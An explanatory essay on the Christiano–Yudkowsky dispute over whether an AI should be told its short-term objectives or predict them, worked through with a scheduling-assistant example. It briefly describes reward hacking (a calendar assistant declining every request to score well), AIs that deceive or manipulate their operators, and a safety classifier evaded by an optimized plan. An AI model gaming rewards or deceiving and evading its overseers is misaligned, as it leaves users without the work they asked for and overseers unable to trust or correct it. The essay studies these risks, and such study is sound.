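# Should an AI be told its short-term objective or learn it? The dispute over how much safety is at stake

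## Two ways to give an AI its short-term objective

AI alignment, the study of how to get AI systems to do what people want, includes the question of where an AI's goals come from. A system that acts for someone, rather than only answering questions, needs a short-term objective, meaning something to do in the next few minutes or days. Its user can state the objective, or the system can learn enough about the user to predict what they would have said and act on that prediction.

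Two alignment researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, argued over this difference in the comments of Arbital, a reference site to which both contributed in the 2010s. Both were discussing AI that works on short-term goals and leaves the long term to people. They disagreed about whether AI is much safer if a person actually supplies each goal. Christiano thought this helps a little and has major drawbacks, while Yudkowsky thought it helps much more than that. They had in mind machines far more capable than any that existed at the time, but a simple office assistant can illustrate the disagreement.

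### One email, three systems

Suppose Ruth has an AI assistant with access to her calendar and email. A roofing contractor writes to ask whether he can come by for an hour on Tuesday, and her Tuesday is nearly full.

If the assistant is a task AI, it leaves the email alone until Ruth gives an order, perhaps "Find him an hour on Tuesday, but don't move any clients." The assistant works out that a staff lunch could shift to Wednesday, shows her the plan, sends two messages once she agrees, and stops. Her order is a stated objective. Under the definition in Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad, human-like abilities), the orders must come from people and each must have a limited scope. Arbital's entry on the *task goal* defines a task as a goal that an AI can satisfy as fully as possible within a bounded region of space, in a limited time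 and with limited effort. Finding an hour for the contractor fits this definition, but "Get me as many new clients as you can" doesn't, since more effort would always bring the AI closer to the goal. As a warning, the entry gives the example of Disney's sorcerer's apprentice, whose broomstick keeps filling a cauldron until the workshop floods. Older texts call a task AI a "genie", a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

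An act-based agent, to use Christiano's term, acts without waiting for Ruth's order. It reads the contractor's email, predicts what she would say if asked, and acts on that prediction by moving the lunch, keeping the client meetings as scheduled and confirming the visit. She may find out only when she next opens her calendar. The agent has predicted its objective, but that objective is still about Tuesday, and the agent has formed no view on whether the roof is worth mending.

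Bostrom uses the word "sovereign" for an AI that acts on its own in pursuit of objectives that may reach far into the future. A sovereign assistant that understood Ruth's finances and hopes well might conclude that she ought to sell the house, and then turn the contractor away and write to an estate agent itself. The decision might be right, but Ruth would have had no say in it.

Despite the name, a sovereign need not have vast power or ambitions. Katja Grace, in *Superintelligence 15*, a reading guide to the relevant chapter of Bostrom's book, pointed out that an AI with an office job and no plans to take over the world would also be a sovereign. According to her summary, Bostrom thinks the distinction between genies and sovereigns is a fine one, and that each type of AI could more or less emulate the others. The labels therefore describe who decides what the system does next, rather than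 how powerful it is.

Most people's first instinct is that the task AI is safer than the sovereign, and Arbital gives reasons for this view. A task AI can ask its user questions partway through a job, provided it notices that something is ambiguous. It needs no more power than the job requires. It is probably easier to convey what "cure cancer" means, including that the cure shouldn't cause side effects or kill patients, than to convey everything people value. But an obedient machine also creates a moral hazard, because whoever commands it faces the temptation to misuse it for as long as it runs.

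Yudkowsky compared a task AI, which checks its plans with people, with a sovereign, which works out for itself what is good. He thought it very plausible that the task AI is much easier to build safely. Christiano replied that he was instead comparing the task AI with the act-based agent. Both rely on people to find short-term steps that lead to good long-term outcomes, so the gap between them is much smaller, and an argument against sovereigns does not necessarily count against act-based agents.

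### How short is short-term?

Ruth wants the contractor to come on Tuesday because the roof leaks. She wants a sound roof so that she can go on living in the house, and the chain of reasons continues up to whatever she thinks makes a life worth living. Her short-term instrumental preferences, at the start of the chain, are about what should happen next, and she holds them mainly as means to further ends. The chain ends with her long-term values.

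In Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, Christiano distinguishes two goals for an AI that learns what its user wants. In ambitious value learning, the AI learns what the user wants in the very long run, well enough to carry on if the user died tomorrow. In pursuing this, it might take steps over months and years that the user would never have chosen. Narrow value learning stays close to what the user is already trying to do. In one of Christiano's examples, the AI learns that he wants an appointment on Tuesday and would rather not inconvenience anyone. Such an AI may correct a slip he would recognize as one, but it does not replace his plans with better ones.

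The ambitious project is hard, and faster computers may not make it easier. People give inconsistent answers even to simple questions about how to weigh their own welfare against other people's, and an AI with very long-run aims would also need answers about technologies and kinds of creature that nobody has met yet. Ruth's wishes about Tuesday are easier to discover. Christiano granted that an AI confined to such wishes wastes any talent it has for planning further ahead than she can. He thought this less damaging than it looks, because people's nearer goals include some powerful ones, such as acquiring resources, understanding the world better and staying in control of their AI systems. An AI could put all its ingenuity into those without a theory of the good life. In *Corrigibility* (2017) he added the user's wish to be able to correct the agent. On his account, an act-based agent turns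 off when its overseer presses the button simply because the overseer prefers it to.

"Narrow" is a matter of degree, however. In Arbital's *Act based agents*, Christiano gives the example of a machine choosing a chess move. A person could have preferences about the move itself (castling looks best), what it leads to (the bishop should survive), the game (a win), what a win would bring (respect for the research team) or something as remote as a fulfilling life. Preferences can also be narrower than the move, covering the separate steps of thought that produce it. Christiano admitted that he could not say exactly what changes as preferences become broader, or at what scale an AI's mistakes stop being harmless.

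Ruth's preferences on Tuesday also range from narrow to broad: the wording of the reply, the hour of the visit, a dry house by winter. An agent that predicts only how she would word a reply is easy to trust but doesn't do much. One that acts on "she'd want the house put in order this year" is far more useful, but it starts to resemble the sovereign in the estate agent example. An argument that act-based agents are safe may hold for narrow preferences and fail for broad ones, while the argument that they are useful tends to depend on the broad ones. Anyone who makes both arguments should therefore make them about equally broad preferences.

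What Ruth "wants" can also mean either what she would say now or what she would prefer after reflection. Suppose she would say four o'clock is fine if asked, but with another minute's thought would remember her daughter's recital at half past. An agent that predicts her answer books four o'clock, while one that predicts her considered preference does not. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, writes in his *List of resolved confusions about IDA* (iterated distillation and amplification, Christiano's scheme for training more and more capable AI under human oversight) that Christiano usually means a person's "actual" preferences, for instance those they would reach after long thought with AI help, rather than those they would state on the spot. Dai also notes that the meaning of "act-based" changed. It once described a simple AI that tries to act as a human would, and later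 came to mean an AI that serves short-term preferences as they would stand after reflection. The later sense requires predictions that are harder to make and harder to check, since Ruth can say what she wants now but cannot easily say what she would want after a week of thought.

### Three kinds of act-based agent

On Arbital, Christiano placed three designs under the act-based heading. They differ in what they try to get right about the user.

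An imitation learner takes the action that the user would tell it to take. After training on three years of Ruth's correspondence, it answers the contractor much as she would have. It probably picks up her failings as well, such as any tendency to double-book in busy weeks. *What is narrow value learning?*, a later post on the same family of methods, treats imitation as the simplest case and notes that it limits the AI to its supervisor's level of performance.

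An approval-directed agent takes the action that the user would most approve of. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* gives the procedure, with a human called Hugh and an agent called Arthur. For each available action *a*, Arthur estimates the rating that Hugh would give it if he considered it at length, and then takes the action for which this estimate is highest:

chosen action = the *a* that maximizes E[Hugh's rating of *a*]

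where E stands for the expected value, an average over everything Arthur is unsure of. In Ruth's case the agent might expect a rating of 0.8 for moving the lunch, 0.4 for offering the contractor seven in the morning and 0.1 for moving a client, and so it moves the lunch. Hugh, or Ruth, need not rate anything. The rating is hypothetical, which is why one person can oversee many such agents at once, and why the imagined Hugh can spend hours on a choice that the real one would never have time for.

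This design can go beyond imitation, since people can often judge work that they could not have produced. But an action has to look good to both parties, so the weaker judge limits how well the AI can perform. In chess, Arthur plays the moves that Hugh would think are good, which may not actually be good. Steven Byrnes returned to the idea in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026) and stressed how much it demands of the hypothetical Hugh. An AI that does serious work would probably evaluate billions or trillions of plans, far too many for human judges, so a learned substitute must do the judging. Byrnes saw two difficulties with this. The substitute may judge differently from the person it stands for, and its judgment may fail exactly where the AI's ideas go beyond what the person understands.

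A narrow value learner infers which action the user would prefer from what the user seems to be trying to achieve, and takes that action. From a few hundred rescheduled meetings, it might infer that Ruth protects her clients and hates early starts. It then looks for the slot that best respects both, which could be one she would not have thought of. *What is narrow value learning?* uses the term more broadly, for any method that produces the behavior people want within some limited domain, including imitation. Its domains range from a person's taste in food to their goals in life. Below, the term has Christiano's sense.

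### Two meanings of "by hand"

Giving an AI its objective "by hand" can mean two quite different things. One is typing an order, as Ruth does. Her order covers one job on one Tuesday, and she can take it back. The other is writing a reward function, which is a rule for scoring the system's behavior. The developer trains the system to maximize that score. A programmer writes the rule once, before anyone uses the assistant, and it shapes how the assistant behaves for every user.

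A hand-written reward function for a calendar assistant might award one point for every meeting request it settles within an hour and subtract five for every double booking. The assistant could score very well by immediately declining every request. This is called reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the makers wanted.

The alternative is to learn the scoring rule from people, and the result is called a reward model. Christiano and several colleagues published an influential version in 2017; as *Value Internalization* (2024) describes it, they trained a reward model on people's judgments between pairs of an agent's behaviors and then used the model to train the agent. The usual recipe goes like this. A person sees two things the system did, say two replies to the contractor, and picks the better one. After many such choices, the developer fits a neural network that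 gives every reply *x* a score *r(x)*, on the assumption that the chance of a person preferring A to B depends only on the difference between the scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores mean even odds, and a two-point lead for A means that about 88 percent of judgments should favor it. The developer fits the network by adjusting it until these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. The developer then trains the assistant by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error process that strengthens whatever earned a high score. People only have to recognize the better of two replies, without writing down what makes a reply good.

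A reward model of this kind summarizes the judgments of the people who made the comparisons, usually paid annotators whom Ruth will never meet. It doesn't predict what she wants on Tuesday. The two choices are therefore independent, and a developer can use a learned reward model to train an assistant that acts only on stated orders. Something close to this is common practice. Seth Herd, in *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025), called instruction-following the de facto main target of current alignment work. For the same product, it may be true both that learned objectives are safer than hand-written ones and that the AI should be told its objective instead of guessing it.

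In Ruth's case, the question is how much safety she loses if the assistant stops asking and starts predicting, and how much work it takes her to answer its questions. Christiano argued in the Arbital comments that making people supply the objective provides "relatively little safety at a great cost" and would leave the system "operating at an incredible disadvantage". Yudkowsky expected it to provide considerably more safety. With reward functions, the hope is instead that learning will add safety, because people's judgments may catch what a programmer forgot to write down. The question there is how many of the programmer's mistakes a reward model removes, and whether that is worth the errors it introduces and the expense of collecting the judgments.

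## Replacing a person's orders with predicted orders

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about this in eleven comments under the page on task-directed AGI, and Christiano wrote the first and the last. The fullest reply is Yudkowsky (2015), *> My weak claim is that the*, dated 31 December. Its title comes from the sentence by Christiano quoted at the top.

Christiano and Yudkowsky both thought that an AI which asks for its objective is safer than one which predicts the answer, but they disagreed about how much safer. Christiano could see only one advantage in asking, which was that the AI would make no prediction errors about people, and he expected most such errors to be harmless. Yudkowsky's reply on Arbital began "Well, YES", because he thought getting those predictions right was a large part of the whole problem. Neither put a number on the difference. Yudkowsky did give a probability above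 50 percent that a sovereign would be a lot harder to build than a cautious task AI, but Christiano wasn't defending sovereigns.

### How the sovereign got into the argument

Christiano wrote in his opening comment that if a task AI is one that relies on people's ability to pick short-term steps with good long-term results, then act-based agents are task AIs too. Yudkowsky defined a task AI differently, as one that carries out goals its programmers choose and leaves it to them to think about how those goals affect the distant future. An act-based agent, as he understood it, has to reproduce that thinking, because it can't predict which plans people would approve without predicting how they would connect the plans to later outcomes. For example, whether Ruth wants the roof patched or replaced may depend on how long she means to stay in the house. She has already taken that into account if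 she gives the order herself, but an assistant that predicts her order has to work out what she would have concluded.

Christiano then asked whether the difference was just that people supply the objective in one case and the AI learns it in the other, and added his verdict that the gain in safety was small and the drawbacks were large. The verdict confused Yudkowsky, who asked for something more concrete and offered his comparison of a task AI with a sovereign. He favored the task AI, but he gave some probability to the possibility that nearly all the difficulty lies in getting an AI to do anything you specify at all, in which case the sovereign would be only 1 percent harder.

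He also said that the task AI would be at no computational disadvantage, but Christiano's complaint was about the human time that goes into every medium- and long-term decision. At this point the two men were considering different alternatives and different kinds of disadvantage, and Christiano proposed a construction to make the comparison exact.

### Building a pseudo-genie

The idea is to start with a task AI and change one thing about it. In its final form the recipe goes like this:

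1. Take a task AI that behaves safely as long as people are involved.
2. Find every point at which it would consult a person or give a person the chance to step in.
3. At each of those points, consult the person with some small probability.
4. The rest of the time, predict how the person would respond and carry on as if they had really said it.

Christiano called the result a pseudo-genie. Suppose Ruth's order-taking assistant stops 2,000 times a year to get an order from her, show her a plan or ask what she meant. With a query rate of one in fifty, the pseudo-genie asks her about 40 times and predicts the other 1,960 answers. It keeps the original assistant's planning methods and caution. The contractor will notice a change only if a prediction differs from what Ruth would have said.

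In an earlier sketch of the idea, the machine predicted only the user's instruction and could still ask the real user questions while carrying it out. The later recipe also uses predictions to replace those questions and the user's opportunities to intervene. The machine therefore has to predict both that Ruth would say "find him an hour" and that she would look at the finished plan and say "stop, not Friday." Christiano noted in the earlier sketch that the user would need to behave slightly differently when instructing such a machine. He didn't explain why, but one plausible reason is that Ruth's answer on the day the machine asks her also affects what it does on the many days it doesn't ask.

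Christiano made two claims about this machine. His **weak claim** was that the pseudo-genie will fail catastrophically only if it predicts inaccurately or the real task AI fails catastrophically.

He thought this was obvious, and it's easy to see why. Put the two machines in the same starting position. If the first prediction matches what the person would have said, both machines do the same thing next, and they arrive at the second consultation in the same position. The same reasoning applies there, and at every later consultation. Write *h*ₜ for the person's answer at consultation *t*, given everything that has happened so far, and *p*ₜ for the answer the pseudo-genie acts on:

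if *p*ₜ = *h*ₜ at every *t*, the two machines take the same actions throughout

The pseudo-genie can then reach a disaster only if the task AI would have reached it as well.

The phrase "given everything that has happened so far" matters because, as Yudkowsky pointed out, a person who has answered the last 99 questions may not behave like a person who has never seen them. If Ruth had approved 99 changes to her calendar herself, she might have noticed that her free Fridays were disappearing. The predictor therefore has to forecast what Ruth would say if she had memories that the real Ruth doesn't have. When the machine finally consults the real Ruth, she has to answer without having seen the earlier questions. Yudkowsky also wanted an assurance that the conversion wouldn't change what the machine shows the person. With those conditions, he more or less accepted the weak claim.

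The claim doesn't establish very much, though. All the added risk comes from errors in the predictions, and the claim leaves open how accurate they will be. Christiano conceded that even the best possible predictor sometimes gets things wrong, and that the relevance of the claim was therefore "not obvious". He hoped that very powerful systems would predict accurately in the situations that actually come up. The claim also doesn't address whether anyone can build the safe task AI that the recipe starts from.

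His strong claim was that if the person behaves sensibly, the pseudo-genie will fail catastrophically only if it makes a prediction that "seems obviously and badly wrong" or if the real task AI fails catastrophically.

This would be worth a good deal more. Nobody can promise to predict Ruth perfectly, but a machine might well manage to avoid ludicrous mistakes about her. Unfortunately the step-by-step argument no longer goes through. One small error puts the pseudo-genie in a position that the task AI would never have reached, and from then on matching behavior can't vouch for it. The strong claim needs a further reason to think that a machine which has gone slightly wrong will stay out of serious trouble. (Christiano set aside one exception, an AI that makes absurd predictions because it suspects it is in a simulation.)

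### Landing in the crater

Christiano supplied such a reason on Arbital's *Act based agents* page. He argued that many interpretations of what people want are wrong but fairly close to the right one. An AI that starts with one of these will still do things like ask the user what to do and avoid manipulating them, which will eventually lead it to the right interpretation. He described a "massive crater" of good-enough behaviors around the right one, so an AI designer only has to land somewhere inside it.

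An AI needs only a vague understanding of people to guess that they wouldn't approve of an action that kills them, and wouldn't take it themselves. Christiano used the same example in his exchange with Yudkowsky. He did not expect a pseudo-genie to predict that he would give an order that would predictably lead to his death, except in unusual cases, such as when he had already agreed to die. That prediction doesn't require a full account of human values or a precise definition of death. He asked whether Yudkowsky really thought such a machine would predict orders that killed its user, and if not, whether losing control of one's machines was so much subtler than dying. Yudkowsky answered the first question "Yes!"

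Christiano accepted that the predictor might make mistakes, but he thought they wouldn't be malignant. He worried about a capable AI working intelligently toward goals foreign to people, and a wrong guess about an order doesn't obviously lead to that. A pseudo-genie that books the contractor for four o'clock, during the recital, has made the same sort of mistake as one that underestimates the traffic. In both cases it does something Ruth doesn't quite want for a while. He argued that anyone who thinks mispredicting people is catastrophic has to explain how it would lead an AI to pursue foreign goals.

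As a safeguard, he also proposed training a classifier to flag any order with at least a 1 percent chance of drawing a vigorous objection from the person. He thought it would catch most of the orders that a person would object to. Most of the protection comes from the low threshold, which stops an order even when the machine is 98 percent sure that nobody would mind. He said this would work only if the classifier judged predicted human orders, which are the ordinary sort of thing people say. He agreed that it may fail on a plan that has been optimized to get past it.

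He also argued that task AIs have the same problem, because he didn't see how an AI could carry out instructions at all without predicting its user about equally well. Ruth's "don't move any clients" leaves open whether an old client who is now a friend counts, and whether cutting a call by ten minutes is "moving" it. If the assistant can fill such gaps reliably, it can probably guess most of her orders too, and if it can't, taking orders from her won't make it very safe. So how much safer asking makes the assistant depends partly on how much an obedient machine still has to guess.

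The crater image is less comforting when the machine rarely asks. An AI with a slightly wrong idea of Ruth corrects itself by consulting her and listening, but the pseudo-genie consults her only one time in fifty. That may be enough when she can fix the mistake afterwards, as with a lunch on the wrong day, but it doesn't help if something irreversible happens before the next consultation. Killing the user is irreversible, but it is also very easy to recognize as unwanted, so it is about the most favorable example Christiano could have chosen. An irreversible step that looks routine would be a harder test of the argument, as would a long series of small errors.

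### Burritos and critical moments

Yudkowsky based his case on the idea that some things about people are far easier to learn than others. In the Arbital comments, he gave the example of asking a cautious, low-impact task AI for a burrito. The job is difficult, but the AI doesn't need to predict what people would think about the long-term effects of AI burrito-making on society, or whether making a burrito was truly the right thing to do, because the person who ordered it has already settled that, however casually. If predicted orders replace the person's orders, the predictor has to settle it instead.

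He reasoned the same way about harm. An AI could follow a rule such as "don't affect things needlessly, and tell me about any large effects you expect." The rule is crude, so the AI will avoid some harmless actions and ask some unnecessary questions, but it can follow the rule without knowing exactly what Ruth would consider harmful. To avoid only what she would consider harmful, with nobody checking, an AI would have to predict her judgments so well that checking would be pointless. Yudkowsky warned that the crude rule is harder to write than it looks, since a naive version could lead an AI to rearrange the whole universe to minimize its "impact". Christiano said he understood the motivation but doubted that the problem was easier.

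The two came closest to a direct clash on this point. If a crude rule and a willingness to check are enough for safe obedience, a task AI can work with a much worse model of people than a pseudo-genie needs, and Christiano's argument that both need equally good predictions fails. Neither had a worked example of such a rule.

Yudkowsky expected the conversion to fail for most of the task AIs that people would want to build, because he didn't expect them to make "knowably reliably accurate predictions" at the most critical junctures. "Knowably" matters as much as "accurate" because someone needs good grounds for trusting a prediction before the machine acts on it. A high average score doesn't provide those grounds. If Ruth's assistant is right 99.5 percent of the time, it gets about ten of its 1,960 predictions wrong. The average is the same whether all ten concern lunches or one concerns the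 sale of her house.

Some of Yudkowsky's pessimism came from the kind of machine he had in mind. Arbital's list of task AIs includes the "behaviorist genie", which understands the material world extremely well but has little or no ability to model human minds. Its page discusses keeping the AI away from topics such as how to manipulate its programmers, for instance by having people approve each new subject before the AI may think about it. This would take a lot of vigilance, particularly if the AI tried to open a new area of human-modeling every second. Such a machine would be bad at predicting its user's orders by design. Christiano commented that the concept might become relevant one day but seemed too improbable to think about yet. He was imagining a powerful general learner that would learn about people as it would about anything else, so he and Yudkowsky had different machines in mind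 at step 1 of the recipe.

Yudkowsky did think that complete coverage might be possible, but it could take a molecule-by-molecule examination of a programmer's brain and "some amount of mindcrime". Mindcrime is Bostrom's term for wrongs done to conscious minds that an AI simulates as part of its thinking.

### The ten barrels

The strong claim permits any prediction that isn't obviously and badly wrong, and Yudkowsky asked who the error has to be obvious to. Suppose a person can look into ten barrels and an AI can't. The first nine hold red balls, and each time the person says "red". The AI then says "red" for the tenth, which holds white balls. The person objects that red is nothing like white, but the error wasn't obvious to the AI, which couldn't see the balls.

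To the person this is a stupid mistake. Given what the AI had seen, it was a sensible guess. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for extrapolating from a run of identical results, makes the chance of another "red" after *n* reds in a row

(*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

which is 10/11, or about 91 percent, after nine barrels. A better reasoner with the same data would have said "red" as well.

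The strong claim can mean two things. If the standard is what a person would find obviously wrong, the claim may be true, but a machine can be very good at prediction and still fail to meet that standard, as the tenth barrel shows. If the standard is what the data make reasonable, a good predictor can meet it, but the claim is false because a reasonable prediction can still be disastrous. Yudkowsky insisted on the first reading. He wrote that the possible gap between what a person would object to and what a good modeler would expect them to object to was "exactly the case for continuing to have humans in the loop".

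Christiano's 1 percent classifier helps with the barrels up to a point. After nine reds, Laplace's rule leaves a chance of about 9 percent that the person would object to "red", so the classifier correctly stops the machine. But it would have stopped the machine at each of the nine earlier barrels too. After 99 reds the chance is 1 in 101, just under the threshold, and the classifier lets the answer through. If the hundredth barrel is the white one, nothing catches the mistake. A real predictor uses much more information than a tally, and it may well distinguish an order to sell a house from a hundred orders about lunch. That works when it can detect the difference that matters. Another weakness is that the pseudo-genie, under Christiano's recipe, consults people at random rather than when its predictions are uncertain, so it would consult someone about the tenth barrel only by luck.

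Christiano addressed a related objection in a comment under the crater argument on Arbital. He reported Yudkowsky's fear that a predictor would come to model people as maximizing expected utility, using values and a decision theory that it had learned slightly wrong. If the learned version recommended something fatal, the machine would predict that people would choose it. Christiano, unconvinced, wrote that a person would see this as a "comically bad prediction", and that everything depends on how hard it is for a machine to notice that the prediction is bad, or at least uncertain. But he also asked how far it seems comical only because we are humans predicting other humans. That question is hard to dismiss, because the person in the barrels story finds the mistake comical for just this reason.

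In Yudkowsky's metaphor, the barrels contain the settings that people have on certain philosophical questions. He called these "reflectively consistent degrees of freedom". Two equally intelligent reasoners may differ on how much a stranger's suffering matters, and each may remain content with its own view after any amount of reflection. Other examples are attitudes to blackmail and to Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises you an astronomically large reward if you hand over your wallet. An agent that multiplies the reward by the tiny chance that the stranger is honest may hand it over. Most people refuse, though few could say exactly what is wrong with the multiplication. More intelligence won't change an agent's setting, because the agent sees nothing to correct. Ruth's correspondence won't show her setting on blackmail if nobody has ever tried to blackmail her.

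Yudkowsky gave the same answer to another of Christiano's suggestions. Christiano had argued that a strictly superhuman AI, better than people even at reasoning about people, would have no reason to involve them, because in Yudkowsky's scenario people were there to contribute an ability the AI lacked. Yudkowsky replied that people also contribute the settings. Christiano responded that predictions about people "almost but not quite" avoid the difficulty.

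What Ruth would say to a blackmailer depends on Ruth, whatever the AI would do in her place, so the AI needs to know her setting but doesn't need to share it. Where her past behavior gives no clue, though, the AI's answer depends on its prior, the assumptions it held before it saw any data. Elsewhere Christiano argued that an act-based agent can use the wrong settings for a time and still end up with the right ones, because it defers to people. A pseudo-genie mostly defers to a prediction of a person's orders, and a prediction that is wrong about the person's setting can't give the AI the right one.

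### How much they settled

By the end, the two agreed on more than their tone suggests. Yudkowsky accepted that if a task AI could reliably and knowably predict the full range of its orders, turning it into a pseudo-genie would take a lot less effort and insight than building it. He also mostly agreed with Christiano's point, as Christiano summarized it, that an AI that works well with human involvement can become one that works well with minimal involvement, given good enough predictions. Yudkowsky's reservation was that "good enough" must mean "really actually accurate". Christiano had already granted that predictors err and that their predictions depend on a prior. In his last comment, Christiano didn't address the barrels. He said he cared about the conversion mainly as one key step in the research he was outlining, and he had earlier called it one step of ten.

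A misunderstanding had made the disagreement look larger than it was. Yudkowsky suspected that Christiano was assuming a solution to the whole problem of building a friendly AI, and objected. Christiano was claiming only what would follow if someone already had a safe task AI. Yudkowsky also doubted approval-directed designs, because a search might turn up a fatal proposal that the person would approve by mistake. That doubt was separate from the question of whether removing the person adds a new danger.

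Yudkowsky thought this disagreement reflected a difference in temperament. He compared building a smarter-than-human AI to building a space shuttle that one cold O-ring can destroy, and didn't think Christiano felt the same way about flaws that look minor. Christiano agreed that they estimated the chance of catastrophe differently. He assumed this was because they had different views of human competence, how quickly AI would advance and the nature of the safety problem. He thought their practical disagreements came more from their different approaches to research.

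In another discussion on Arbital, Christiano suggested that they could at least agree that the question was empirical. His example was the order "paint all the cars pink". An act-based AI would treat the order as evidence about which individual steps the user would approve, and it would have to learn that people reject plans with huge side effects. Researchers can test how hard that is to learn, but Yudkowsky worried that they might not find out in time. If simple systems misbehaved, Christiano could say that better prediction would fix the problem, and Yudkowsky could answer that the world might end first. If the systems behaved well, Yudkowsky could object that the test problems were too similar to the training problems to show how the systems would handle unfamiliar ones. He did not object to trying both approaches in parallel.

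The evidence so far favors Christiano on the easier part of the question. By 2023 the language model GPT-4 could distinguish good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person, and any current assistant can easily predict that a user would rather not die. We can infer much less from this about the tenth barrel, because people know the answers to the questions on which such models do well.

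### Taylor's account of the wider disagreement

This was part of a larger dispute, which Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked, later tried to describe. She saw it as a disagreement over whether to focus on aligning "messy" AI, which developers find by training or brute-force search, or on developing AI from clear principles similar to those of probability theory. By her account, both camps believed that powerful AI could have goals very different from human ones and would tend to deceive its operators, and that patching individual failures wouldn't fix the underlying problem. But the MIRI side wanted to understand reasoning well enough to explain why an AI does what it does, while Christiano wanted a method for turning whatever capabilities the field produces into equally powerful aligned ones, unless someone could show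 a fundamental obstacle.

Taylor considered the focus on people's narrow, short-term values one of Christiano's most important ideas. She thought people at MIRI distrusted it mainly because it was vague, and because puzzles such as decision theory might come back once someone made it precise. She expected it to avoid those puzzles, and suggested checking by building toy agents that have narrow values but no complete set of goals, though she wouldn't have been too surprised if this turned out to be very messy.

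In a later discussion she passed on an argument from her colleague Nate Soares that applies to the pseudo-genie. A machine that successfully predicts a person's plans probably works out what the person is trying to achieve and then does its own planning toward that goal, since simulating the person's brain would take far too much computation. Such a machine might be excellent at planning but mediocre at identifying goals. It would predict well during training and then occasionally produce a highly competent plan for the wrong objective.

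This is a possible answer to Christiano's question of how a wrong prediction about a person could turn into the intelligent pursuit of foreign goals. If the pseudo-genie predicts Ruth's next order using a planner that is wrong about what she wants, the predicted order may be a well-planned step toward a goal she doesn't have, rather than a clumsy guess. Taylor wasn't fully convinced by the argument and said she was trying to put it in its best form. Christiano mostly agreed that a machine able to predict people on hard problems would have to do some goal-directed planning of its own, and that building one offers as many chances for disaster as building general AI. But he disagreed about what researchers should conclude from this.

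## How prediction errors add up over many decisions

In the same exchange, Yudkowsky described how individually sensible predictions can add up to a failure. Suppose a person would say some important thing in about 1 round of commands out of 100. In any one round they probably won't say it, so it is sensible for a machine to predict that they won't. But if the machine predicts this in all 100 rounds, the important thing goes unsaid, which in his example is a catastrophe.

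### A remark that comes once in a hundred rounds

Say that Ruth's assistant puts 100 plans to her, one after another, and each time there is a 1 percent chance that she answers "Hold on, has anyone renewed the insurance?" If the rounds are independent, the chance that she says it at least once is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63 percent

A machine that always acts on her most likely answer never mentions the insurance. It is right in 99 percent of rounds, but all of its errors are failures to mention the insurance.

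Another machine could draw its prediction at random with the correct odds, so that it predicts silence 99 times in 100 and the remark once. It brings up the insurance in 63 percent of runs, just as Ruth would, but it is the less accurate of the two machines per round. It agrees with her in 0.99² + 0.01², or about 98 percent, of rounds, because it sometimes speaks when she would stay quiet, or the reverse. A developer who chose the predictor with the better score per round would therefore choose the one that never makes the remark.

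Now suppose a pseudo-genie asks the real Ruth in 5 percent of rounds and acts on her most likely answer in the rest. She can make the remark only in rounds when the machine asks her, so the chance that she makes it is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 per round. Over 100 rounds, the chance that she makes it at least once is 1 − 0.9995^100, or about 5 percent. To raise that chance to even half of the original 63 percent, the machine would have to ask her in about 38 percent of rounds.

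| Who answers | Rounds answered as Ruth would | Chance that the remark comes up in 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 100% | 63% |
| Likeliest answer | 99% | 0% |
| Likeliest answer, with Ruth asked in 5% of rounds | 99.05% | 5% |
| Answers drawn with the correct odds | 98.02% | 63% |

Drawing answers at random works for independent remarks, but most remarks have a cause. If Ruth asks about the insurance because a particular plan involves men on her roof, a machine that raises it over some other plan can ask as often as she would and still approve the plan that needed the objection. The odds have to be right for each plan, not just on average across all plans.

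Yudkowsky also considered a person checking a plan from ten angles. If Ruth has an independent 40 percent chance of spotting a flaw at each check, she spots it at least once with probability 1 − 0.6^10, which is over 99 percent. But she is more likely to miss it than spot it at any one check, so a prediction that takes the most likely result each time has her missing it all ten times. Yudkowsky thought this exact case was unlikely because real people who miss a flaw at one check tend to miss it at others. A flaw that could get past the predicted person would then probably fool the real one at some point too. He worried more about small divergences that build up gradually.

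### When the answer depends on what came before

He also guessed that Christiano would reply that by the hundredth round, a person who hasn't yet made the remark should be very likely to make it, so predicting silence at that point would be a large and obvious error. This is a good reply whenever people react to what has accumulated over earlier rounds.

Suppose that each plan takes away another of Ruth's free Fridays, and that if she has kept quiet so far, her chance of objecting in round *t* is *t* percent. The real Ruth is more likely than not to have objected by round 12. Her chance of staying silent through the first 50 rounds is less than one in a million. But a machine that acts on her most likely answer in each round doesn't change course until round 51, when an objection first becomes more likely than silence. The machine does correct itself, as Christiano would expect, but 39 rounds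 late.

Whether that matters depends on what happened in the 39 rounds, and lost Fridays are a nuisance. Yudkowsky's harder case is a slow decline over a million simulated rounds, with no last round at which silence becomes absurd. A better machine could track how likely it is that Ruth would have objected to something by now, and stop when that probability gets high. To do this, it would have to predict whole sequences of answers instead of one answer at a time.

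Occasional questions to the real Ruth are of limited help here because she hasn't seen the earlier rounds. In round 60 she answers as she would have in round 1 unless the machine first explains the history, which takes some of the time the predictions were supposed to save.

### Copying someone who never makes your mistakes

Researchers in imitation learning encountered the same problem with cars and video games. The machine learns from recordings of a person doing a task and then takes over. Its own actions determine which situations it faces, and these may differ from those in the recordings. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that errors can therefore compound, and that the loss can grow with the square of the length of the task.

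The reasoning is short. Let the copy make a mistake with probability ε per step in the situations that the person gets into, and let the task last *T* steps. After its first mistake the copy may find itself somewhere the person never went. The recordings don't cover that place, so in the worst case the copy gets everything wrong from then on. It has *T* chances to slip and up to *T* steps to spoil each time:

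expected mistakes ≤ *T*²ε

At an error rate of one per 1,000 steps, the limit for a 100-step task is 10 mistakes, although the error rate alone would suggest 0.1. For a 1,000-step task, the limit is 1,000 mistakes, so the copy may get every step wrong.

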